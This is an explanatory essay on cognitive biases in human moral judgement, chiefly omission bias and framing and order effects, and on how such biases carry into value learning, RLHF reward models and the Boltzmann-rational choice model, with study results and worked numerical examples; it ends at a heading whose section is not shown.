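# Cognitive biases in human moral judgement and what they mean for learning human values

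## What does it mean to learn human values from people's judgements?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. Much of the data consists of moral judgements, which are people's views that an act, a policy or a person is right, wrong, better, worse or to blame. Engineers collect these judgements, fit a mathematical function to them, and train a system to score well on that function. Psychologists have long documented that moral judgements vary with features many people would call irrelevant. People often judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act (omission bias), and a change of wording alone can change which of two options they prefer (a framing effect). The algorithm may learn these effects along with whatever people care about.

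AI alignment research has no settled meaning for the word "values". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described them. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% started from principles. These shares are uncertain, because readers coding the same paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined value. The sample also grew out of citations to four papers closely tied to training on human preferences, so a lean towards preferences is unsurprising. Still, using preferences is convenient for engineers, because a person can choose the better of two answers in seconds and values can't be collected that way.

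### What counts as a moral judgement

People make a moral judgement when they "appraise an object in light of moral norms" (Malle and Robbins, *Modern Moral Psychology*). *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) sorts these appraisals into four classes. Evaluations call something good or bad. Norm judgements call an action permissible, required or forbidden. Wrongness judgements identify intentional violations. Blame judgements take more into account than the other three, including what the agent intended and whether they could have prevented the outcome.

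The distinctions matter to anyone who collects data. In one experiment that Malle describes, researchers asked some participants whether a person may switch a runaway train onto a track where it will kill one person instead of several, and 65% called this permissible. If "morally wrong" just meant "not permissible", about 35% of other participants should have called the switch wrong, but 49% did. Malle also cites studies in which ratings of "wrong", "impermissible" and "blameworthy" hardly differed, so the gap may depend on how researchers set up the question. Still, a learner that pools answers about permissibility and wrongness may well be mixing two quantities.

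### Heuristics, bias and noise

A heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one. Someone who does not know whether suicide or homicide kills more people may judge by how easily examples of each come to mind. Moral rules of thumb work in a similar way. "Do not lie" is good guidance in nearly every situation, but not when a lie would save a life. People keep such shortcuts because they are quick and mostly right.

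A bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect it. People dispute which things should make no difference to a moral verdict, so they can also disagree about whether a particular shift is a bias. Noise is variation with no consistent direction, as when one person judges the same kind of case more harshly than another does.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but off the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter around it. Someone who sees only the back of the target can measure the scatter but can't tell whether a tight cluster is on the bull's-eye. Researchers who study moral judgement are mostly in the same position. They can measure how widely people disagree about euthanasia without knowing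 who is right, but they can't measure how far the average opinion is from the right answer without knowing that answer. They can still detect some bias by comparing responses to two wordings of the same case. If the wording shouldn't matter but the average responses differ, at least one average is off, though the comparison alone can't show which.

Disagreement between two annotators (the people who rate or compare cases to produce training data) needs careful interpretation, because it may be noise or an honest difference in what they value. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability and adds that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical.

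Bias and noise need different remedies because collecting more ratings reduces noise but does not remove a bias that annotators share. Suppose the right rating for an act is 60 on a 100-point scale, and 1,000 annotators rate it with independent errors whose standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 20 points. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of 20/√1,000, or about 0.6 points. If something in the question also pushes every annotator up by 10 points, the average will be near 70. With 10,000 annotators, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points but the average stays near 70, so the larger sample only increases confidence in the wrong rating.

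The same example illustrates an identity Kahneman gives in the interview, that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. For a single annotator this is 100 + 400 = 500, so noise makes up four-fifths of the error. For the average of 1,000 annotators it is 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, nearly all of it bias. Averaging reduces noise this much only if the annotators' errors are independent. Errors they share, perhaps because they read the same instructions or grew up in the same culture, do not cancel.

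### How to read an effect size

Psychologists report the strength of a shift as an effect size, most often Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The 10-point push above, with a standard deviation of 20 points, gives d = 0.5. Hedges' g is a version of d that corrects its slight overestimate in small samples. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, also recommends a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random person from the higher group scores above a random person from the lower one. For bell-shaped data with equal spread, the conventional benchmarks for d correspond to the following chances.

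| d | Conventional label | Chance that the higher group's member scores higher | Shift on a scale with a spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 56% | 4 points |
| 0.5 | medium | 64% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | large | 71% | 16 points |

Lakens calls labels such as "small" arbitrary and warns against using them rigidly. Value learning gives a good reason to agree, because a "small" shift of 4 points is hard to notice in any one person's answers but is more than six times the noise that remains in the average of 1,000 annotators.

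Published effects also tend to be too large. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compared 900 randomly drawn effects with 93 from preregistered studies, in which researchers publicly commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data. The median correlation was 0.36 in the ordinary studies and 0.16 in the preregistered ones. Part of that gap may be due to study type, since experiments were more than twice as common in the preregistered group. A replication project that Schäfer and Schwarz cite avoids this problem by repeating the same 28 studies, and its median effect size (d) was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the originals. A single striking result about moral judgement therefore deserves less trust than one that has been replicated.

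### From choices, comparisons and principles to a learned objective

Inverse reinforcement learning works from choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Imagine a learner with records of how a dispatcher sends out ambulances:

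1. The designers choose features that could matter, such as the number of people hurt, the severity of their injuries and the driving time.
2. They assume that the dispatcher's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.
3. They assume a link between reward and behaviour. In the maximum-entropy version, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out, the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its reward.
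4. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the recorded dispatches are as probable as possible.

A heavy weight on severity would then count as evidence that the dispatcher values treating the worst injuries first. The textbook calls the problem ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. One of them assigns zero reward to everything, which makes all actions equally good. Malle and Robbins also caution that moral behaviour and moral judgement rest on distinct processes, so what a dispatcher habitually does may not match what the dispatcher would call right.

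Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works mainly from comparisons, and it has become a standard way to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into reward modelling and fine-tuning. In practice the steps are these:

1. A language model writes two answers to one prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Many annotators do this for many prompts.
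2. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The usual recipe, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to take a language model, attach a small extra layer that outputs one number, and train it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones.
3. The original language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

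In the third step, the reward model's predictions replace the annotators' judgements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the second step as logistic regression on differences in reward, and calls the reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every answer's score would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged.

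Some developers depart from this recipe. Smart and colleagues describe many papers in which other language models make the comparisons instead of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open collection of human comparisons, also trains reward models that write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Ratings can also replace comparisons, and the reward model then learns to predict the number an annotator would give. Neither format guarantees consistent answers. In a survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), two of 15 people moved a rating by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale between two wordings with the same meaning, though two people are too few to separate an effect of wording from ordinary variation. A deeper worry is that some annotators may have had no preference until someone asked. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs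 in RLHF* (2025) cites psychological work on these constructed preferences, which people form as they answer.

People can also say directly what they care about. For *Beyond Preferences* (2026), researchers generated written sets of principles, or constitutions, from people's reasons and values. They then asked 51 participants to compare two whole constitutions and another 50 to rate single principles for qualities such as fairness and clarity. To turn a constitution into an objective, developers can have a language model compare answers against the text and use its judgements to train a reward model as before. A person or machine still has to judge how the principles apply. For example, "avoid harm" does not settle what to do when both acting and waiting will hurt someone.

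### The Boltzmann-rational model

Choices and comparisons are useful only with some assumption about how a person's values lead to them. Most researchers use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. For two options A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

P is the probability that the person picks A over B. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are numbers for how much the person values each option, and exp means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If r(A) is 3 and r(B) is 2, A is better by one unit. With β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option, so P is 50%. With β = 0.5, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and P is 1/1.61, or 62%. With β = 5, exp(−5) is about 0.007 and P is above 99%.

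*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) defends the formula by deriving it as the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions about a person who does well enough on average without always finding the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants the formula's practical appeal but argues that inferring values accurately needs richer models of how people with limited time and attention choose.

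A learner uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from choices. If annotators pick A 75% of the time, then β multiplied by the reward gap must be about 1.1. The gap is therefore about 1.1 if β is 1, and about 2.2 if β is 0.5. The comparisons determine only the product, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate β without some known reward to calibrate against. Researchers commonly set β to 1.

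Whatever its value, β describes random noise. When two options are equally good, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen, and it has no term for a bias that most people share. Suppose that A and B are equally good, but the wording leads three-quarters of annotators to choose A. The learner will estimate that A is better by 1.1 units, and more comparisons with the same wording will only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate.

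Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested how much damage this can do. They took questions designed to trigger known reasoning errors, paired the least biased answer with the most biased one, and built training data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. Their language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training and 1.8% of the time after RLHF with β fixed at 1. This is far below the 25% of comparisons that the right answer had won, probably because the reward model learns which answer usually wins and fine-tuning then pushes towards the highest score. Other fixed values of β did no better, which fits the formula, since a different constant changes the size of the reward gap but cannot reverse it.

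The comparisons in that experiment were simulated, and the questions had right answers, which moral questions often lack. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) is more hopeful. Its experiments suggest that a Boltzmann model with a β learned from data can approximate many systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. A lower β makes a learner more cautious, but with comparisons alone it will not reverse a ranking inferred from a biased majority.

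The first question is which shifts in people's moral judgements are errors. Horter and colleagues concede that overriding people's express choices risks paternalism. The answer depends partly on why anyone consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority to decide. A shift that would be an error in supplying evidence may be a legitimate decision for an annotator with authority to decide. The second question is whether, once people agree on the errors, a learner can remove them when its data contain values and errors together.

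## Do people judge harmful acts worse than equally harmful inaction?

Many people do, a tendency called omission bias. The term also covers a preference for inaction whatever its outcome. Many people show neither tendency, and estimates of the average effect depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### The founding experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine prevents the flu completely, but its side effects kill some children. Participants ticked each vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old. A parent who only wanted the child to survive would accept any rate up to 9. The highest rate participants accepted averaged about 5.5, and it hardly changed when they decided whether to support a law requiring vaccination.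 Someone with that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000 and leave their child exposed to a flu that kills 10.

Only about 20 people answered this version, and their answers varied a good deal. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that some would tolerate no vaccine deaths at all. It is less clear how many showed the bias. The 1994 paper reports that most participants answered well below 9, but the original paper says that most people in its experiments showed no bias.

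Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that such answers show a general preference for inaction. Critics of the method object that balancing small probabilities is hard, and that simply asking people whether they would vaccinate would be a better measure. Connolly and Reb's own participants leaned towards vaccination. Evidence from real decisions is inconclusive. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed readers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Readers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. But those who refused it were also more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, which is a reason to refuse even without omission bias.

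In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) avoided probabilities by asking people to judge someone else's behaviour. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to play Ivan, a much stronger opponent. Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper. In some endings John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Ivan orders the dressing unprompted and John says nothing. Either way, Ivan gets the stomach ache that John hoped for. The researchers showed 57 students the endings side by side and asked them to rate how immoral John was in each on a 100-point scale. Thirty-seven (65%) rated silence less bad than recommending the dressing, and one did the reverse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or stays silent, and 39 students (68%) judged the lie worse. Most of the other students rated the act and the silence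 equally, and those who did distinguish them put them about 28 points apart on average.

Perhaps participants assumed that John wanted the harm more if he recommended the dressing. Spranca and colleagues therefore rewrote the endings for a second experiment, so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. Across both stories, about a third of the people who saw equal intentions showed the bias. That is half the earlier share, but the researchers had also changed how they asked for judgements and no longer told participants the outcome.

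### Replication and meta-analysis

Critics also suspected that the effect depended on showing people both endings. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, preregistered a replication in which each of 313 American participants read only one ending of each story. Participants still rated acts as more immoral than omissions (d = 0.45 for the tennis player and 0.47 for the witness). When John's trick worked, the average immorality rating was 78 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. Participants also awarded the victims more compensation after an act (d = 0.53 and 0.40). FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1991 paper and records it as successful.

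Converted to the same scale, the original effects were 1.21 and 1.46, nearly three times as large as the new ones. This comparison is rough because the original figures come from differences within each person's answers, while the new ones come from differences between people.

A drawback of showing one ending at a time is that readers can't see that the intention is the same in the other ending. Jamison and colleagues found that participants thought the lying witness had a stronger intent to harm than the silent one (d = 0.58). Part of the harsher judgement may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about motive. Annotators who rate one case at a time can't compare intentions across the two cases either.

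The most systematic summary is *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Yeung, Yay and Feldman. They first estimated the average effect at g = 0.80, but their final analysis, which covers 49 effects from 21 samples, puts it at 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Effects were stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias, the tendency to publish striking findings more often than dull ones, gave mixed results, though the effect remained after most of the corrections.

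This interval is wide enough to allow very different conclusions. A random person judging the act would give a harsher rating than a random person judging the omission 54% of the time at 0.14, and 71% of the time at 0.77. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average shift could be between 3 and 15 points, and even a 3-point shift would be detectable in the average of 1,000 annotators.

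The interval also describes only the average effect, and the effect in a particular kind of case can fall outside it. In the early analysis, Yeung and colleagues attributed 94% of the variation among results to real differences between studies rather than chance, and a few studies found little effect or the opposite one. Because the effect varies this much, it would be a mistake to treat 0.45 as a constant to subtract from moral ratings.

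### Punishment with real money

In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had people pay to punish other players, rather than condemn an imaginary tennis player for free. In their main experiment, 210 people played repeated rounds in groups of five. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of money, making a victim lose 120. Two others could then undo the victim's loss by pressing a green button, at a total cost to them of 40 units. If nobody did, a bystander could propose fines for the taker and for the two who had failed to help. The fines took effect if the victim agreed, and the bystander and victim together paid one unit for every three units of fines.

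Bystanders proposed to fine only the taker in 15% of these cases, only the non-helpers in 5%, both in 35% and nobody in 45%. The shares were similar in a mirrored version, where harm required two takers and one non-helper, even though fining the single non-helper would have been the cheaper deterrent. Bystanders also proposed somewhat larger fines for taking than for not helping. They still punished acts more than inaction when punishment was costly, but most who fined anyone fined both takers and non-helpers. One weakness of the design is that the takers always moved first, which may have made them look more responsible.

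### Four patterns that look alike

In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban argue that researchers wrongly merged judgements of others, such as punishing a taker, with people's own choices between acting and not acting. They suggest that people choose harmful omissions partly because they expect others to judge them less severely. In their experiment, one player divided money with another and could let a selfish default go through by doing nothing. Players did this more often when a third person could punish them, even though the default was a poor option for them too. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* compared active with passive generosity in the laboratory and found no omission effect in people's choices. Both results fit the meta-analysis, which found a weaker effect in decisions than in judgements.

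Two further patterns can pass for omission bias, and each of the four needs its own comparison.

| Pattern | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher judgement of acts | Rating a lie worse than a misleading silence | Same harm and same intention, by act or by omission |
| Preference for inaction | Declining a treatment that lowers the overall risk | Same dilemma, with the outcomes of acting and not acting swapped |
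| Preference for the status quo | Keeping the shares one already owns | Same options, with a different one as the current state |
| Beliefs about causation or intent | Thinking the silent witness meant less harm | Direct questions about cause and intent, or a story that fixes both |

The status quo is an especially common confound, because keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated inaction from the status quo by using stories in which change happens by default. For example, an investment manager will move a client's money into new shares unless the client objects, so keeping the old shares requires action. Fifty people chose between options they had earlier adjusted to be about equally attractive. When two versions of a story differed only in which option required action, participants changed their choice about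 a quarter of the time, and 72% of those changes favoured inaction. When the versions differed only in which option was the status quo, 51% of the changes favoured the status quo, which is no better than chance.

A preference for inaction may thus explain much, but not all, of what earlier studies called status quo bias. In their 1994 experiments, Baron and Ritov also found a separate preference for the status quo, and they cite a similar result from Schweitzer.

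### How paired frames isolate the preference for inaction

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) describes the usual moral dilemma as one in which acting causes some harm to prevent greater harm. A person who declines to act may be following a rule against causing harm or may simply prefer not to act, and their answer to a single dilemma can't show which.

Paired frames present the same dilemma twice but swap the outcomes of acting and not acting. *OMIT the Action* (2026), which introduces a test of omission bias for language models, uses the case of an injured deer. In one frame, someone will put the deer down only if the respondent acts. In the other, someone will put it down unless the respondent acts. Comparing the two answers separates a preference about what happens to the deer from a preference about acting.

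| Acts when acting brings euthanasia? | Acts when acting prevents euthanasia? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Favours euthanasia in both frames |
| No | Yes | Opposes euthanasia in both frames |
| No | No | Prefers inaction, whatever happens to the deer |
| Yes | Yes | Prefers action, whatever happens to the deer |

Counting how often people choose inaction in the first frame alone would mix those who oppose euthanasia with those who would rather not act.

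The same logic can be used to measure the size of the preference if people give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. In another experiment, Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to imagine being a physician whose patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure removes that risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. A second version of the scenario swaps the two percentages. Participants rated both options from −100 to 100.

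| Frame | Treating | Not treating | Lead of the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating is safer | 53.4 | −38.0 | 91.4 |
| Not treating is safer | −51.5 | 62.9 | 114.4 |

If only the risk mattered, the safer option would lead by the same amount in both frames. Suppose instead that lower risk is worth R points and inaction is worth I points. The safer option then leads by R − I = 91.4 points when it is treating and by R + I = 114.4 points when it is not treating. Together, the two equations give R = 102.9 and I = 11.5.

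Participants also answered as patients deciding for themselves and as public health officials. Averaged over the three roles, inaction raised an option's rating by 16 points, while a risk five percentage points lower raised it by about 103, roughly six times as much. The bonus for inaction was seldom large enough to make participants prefer the riskier option. They rated that option higher in 13% of comparisons when it was inaction, and in 2% when it was treatment. Carelessness alone should produce both kinds of reversal about equally often, so it cannot explain the gap.

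The method works only if nothing else changes between the frames. For instance, stopping something already under way can mean overruling another person, which is a moral consideration in its own right. Even when nothing else changes, the method doesn't show whether a preference for inaction is an error or a principle the person would defend.

### Why people judge acts more harshly

**Causation.** People may hold a person less responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. Of the 26 students in the original tennis experiment who showed the bias and gave usable answers about causation, 22 said that John played a greater causal role when he recommended the dressing and that this justified their ratings. A later experiment in the same paper compared two omissions. A soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission lets an order go unheard. In one version, he leaves an antenna pointing the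 wrong way. In the other, his body is blocking the antenna and he doesn't move. Fourteen of 27 participants judged the blocking worse, and nobody judged it better. The soldier does nothing in either version, but in the blocking version the order would have got through if he had not been there.

Participants in the vaccination study likewise tolerated about 7 deaths per 10,000 when vaccinated children died because the vaccine had failed to stop the flu, but only about 5.5 when its side effects killed them. Siegel, Crockett and Dolan go further in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, treating causal attribution as the main explanation of omission bias.

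Newer evidence is weaker. Jamison and colleagues found only small differences in perceived causation (d = 0.21 to 0.27), and they measured it by asking whether the actor understood the effect of his or her behaviour, which is closer to foresight than to causation. In a second experiment by Handfield and colleagues, participants rated taking as more of a cause than failing to help, but these ratings did not clearly predict whom they punished. The experiment had only 23 groups, so it could easily have missed a real link.

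People infer more intent from acts than from inaction, as the replication showed, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a third of participants still distinguished between the two after agreeing that the intentions were equal. A railway story from the 1991 paper also suggests that intent isn't the whole explanation. A mechanic can switch a runaway train between a track with three workers and a track with two. If the distinction came from reading stronger intentions into acts, people should praise helpful switching about as much as they condemn harmful switching. Of 32 participants, 21 ranked switching the train towards three workers below letting it roll towards three, and none ranked it above. But only ten ranked switching it towards two workers above letting it roll towards two, and nine ranked it below.

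**Anticipated regret.** People may avoid acting because they expect to regret a bad outcome more if their action caused it. Baron and Ritov described two investors who had both ended up with the less profitable shares, one by switching and the other by doing nothing. Of 62 students, 68% thought the one who had done nothing would feel better. But in the replication of the tennis and witness stories, participants attributed slightly more regret to those who had stayed silent. This tests the idea only indirectly, because a wrongdoer's remorse differs from the regret a person expects before a choice. Anticipated regret can also favour action. In eight of nine cross-sectional studies reviewed in *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination by focusing on anticipated affect*, people who expected to regret not being vaccinated were more likely to intend to get the vaccine.

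Laws and everyday rules forbid many more acts than omissions, so people may be applying the rules they know. In the main punishment experiment, 51% of participants thought it fairer to fine takers than non-helpers, 30% thought both equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to fine non-helpers. Participants who saw the largest difference in fairness spent an estimated 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while those who saw no difference spent 0.6 more. Handfield and colleagues asked about fairness after the game, so participants may have been justifying what they had already done.

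Norms and causal beliefs are also hard to separate, because people use norms to decide what counts as a cause. If two people take the last pens from a cup and only one is breaking a rule, observers hold the rule-breaker more responsible for the missing pens. Asking people what caused a harm may therefore partly measure which rules they accept.

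## How much do wording and order change moral judgements?

Both wording and the order in which people read cases can shift moral judgements a good deal. In published experiments, describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost moves answers by about half a standard deviation on average, though correcting for missing studies reduces this to about a fifth. Order has a comparable effect on some dilemmas and very little on others. Professional philosophers appear to be just as susceptible as other academics.

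### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known demonstration is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that is about to kill 600 people. For one group the outcomes are described as lives saved, and for another as deaths.

| Wording | Safe programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
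| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody |
| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will |

Both rows describe the same outcomes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Yet *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% of participants favoured the safe programme in the "saved" wording and only 22% in the "die" wording. Psychologists call this a valence framing effect, because one description is positive and the other negative.

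A learner would draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of answers. With β fixed at 1, the Boltzmann-rational formula puts the safe programme's value 0.94 units above the other programme's when 72% of people choose it, and 1.27 units below when 22% do.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, looked for similar effects in dilemmas where one set of people or another must die. Half of their participants read a "kill" wording and half a "save" wording. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. People agreed more readily to divert the trolley when the question was about saving the five than when it was about killing the one. These wordings draw attention to different people, whereas those in the disease problem restate a single fact. But as Demaree-Cotton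 (2014) points out in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, participants knew with either wording that if the trolley was diverted, five people would live and one would die.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, also found that wording affected moral judgements. They gave 591 students positive, neutral or negative versions of the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path.

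Some researchers doubt that even the disease problem's two wordings are equivalent. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the safe programme really is more attractive in the first wording, and it is sensible to switch programmes when the wording changes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave academics two problems of this kind, one in each wording. They reason that if Mandel were right, the wording should have affected the second problem as much as the first. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those given by people who had read the opposite wording first. This counts against Mandel's argument but doesn't refute it, because participants might have repeated their first choice to be consistent,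 however they read the numbers.

### How many people would change their verdict?

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments from 109 published articles, with 49,564 participants. In experiments where different people read the two wordings, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). Small studies tended to report larger effects, and suspiciously many results only just reached statistical significance. Both patterns suggest publication bias. The researchers corrected for it with trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing results until the set is symmetrical around its average. This added 93 results and lowered the estimate to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28).

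We can convert these effect sizes into percentages by assuming that people's leanings towards an option follow a bell curve and that each person chooses the option if their leaning passes a threshold. If opinion is about evenly divided overall, an effect of 0.50 moves support by about 20 percentage points and an effect of 0.22 by about 9. The table compares these figures with the results from the original disease problem and from the first problem that Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered.

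| Source of the figures | Safe option, "saved" wording | Safe option, "die" wording | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Philosophers in 2015 | 68% | 21% | 47 |
| Other academics in 2015 | 57% | 17% | 40 |
| Average effect, d = 0.50 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Corrected effect, d = 0.22 | 54.4% | 45.6% | 9 |

The corrected average is probably too low for the disease problem. The 2015 gaps come from nearly 1,400 people, so small studies going unpublished can hardly explain them. The average is also an uncertain guide to other moral questions, because about 85% of the effect sizes in the meta-analysis come from the disease problem or close variants. McDonald and colleagues found a slightly smaller effect where no lives were at stake (0.43, against 0.51 where lives were at stake). That difference could easily be chance, but they had only 25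 results where no lives were at stake. By their estimate, effects also varied so much between studies that the true effect in any one setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1.

The gap between two groups gives only the minimum share of people who would change their answer if the wording changed. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say yes to one wording and 40 to the other. The 20-point gap could mean that 20 people would switch from yes to no and nobody else would move, or that 35 would switch from yes to no and 15 from no to yes. At least 20% of people would change their verdict at the uncorrected average, at least 9% at the corrected one, and at least half in the original disease problem. Some of the switching above these minimums could be noise, since people may also change their answers when they read the same wording twice.

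Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that measuring the extent of framing effects requires showing both versions to the same people. They did so for four types of moral framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Only 19 of the articles in the meta-analysis used this design. The average effect in those articles was 0.67, but this can't be compared with 0.50 because it is measured relative to the spread of changes within people instead of the spread of answers between them.

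### The order of cases

In their 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked 497 philosophers and 921 other academics to rate actions that kill one person to save five. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

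| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, people who read Switch first rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good, while those who had just judged one of the other cases rated it as very slightly bad. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between Switch and Push. The share who rated them the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

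Other experiments have found the same lopsided pattern. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, presented five trolley cases, starting with either the most or the least acceptable. According to Demaree-Cotton's summary, 32% of participants opposed diverting the trolley when the most acceptable case came first, and 68% did when the least acceptable came first. The corresponding figures for pushing the man were 76% and 80%. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

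The lopsidedness may arise because Switch is more ambiguous, an explanation that Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, take from work by Wiegmann and Waldmann. In Push, saving the five requires killing the man, but readers of Switch can imagine that the trolley stops before it reaches the one worker on the side track. A clear case may then change how people see an unclear one, but not the reverse. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, note rival explanations, including that people revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. They also consider such effects small, because in an earlier experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman order moved ratings of Switch-type cases by only half a point on the seven-point scale. In 2015 it moved them by a full point.

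The order of information within a single story matters much less. Leloup and colleagues wrote 64 stories about everyday accidents and misdeeds. In one, Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan, believing either that the shelf will hold or that it will break, and Nathan either gets hurt or doesn't. In some versions Steve's belief comes before the outcome, and in others it comes after. Thirty-seven students assigned punishment from 0 to 6, and gave slightly more weight to whatever they read last. A harmful intention raised punishment by 0.12 points more when it came last than when it came first, and a harmless outcome lowered it by 0.17 points more. By comparison, a harmful intention itself added about 2.9 points.

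Leloup and colleagues also tested the order of questions in a second experiment, which asked how wrong an action was and how much punishment it deserved. Judging wrongness first changed people's answers about punishment, but judging punishment first did not change their answers about wrongness. The researchers suggest that punishment is the harder judgement, because people weigh both intention and outcome when they punish but rely mainly on intention when they judge wrongness.

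### Does philosophical training help?

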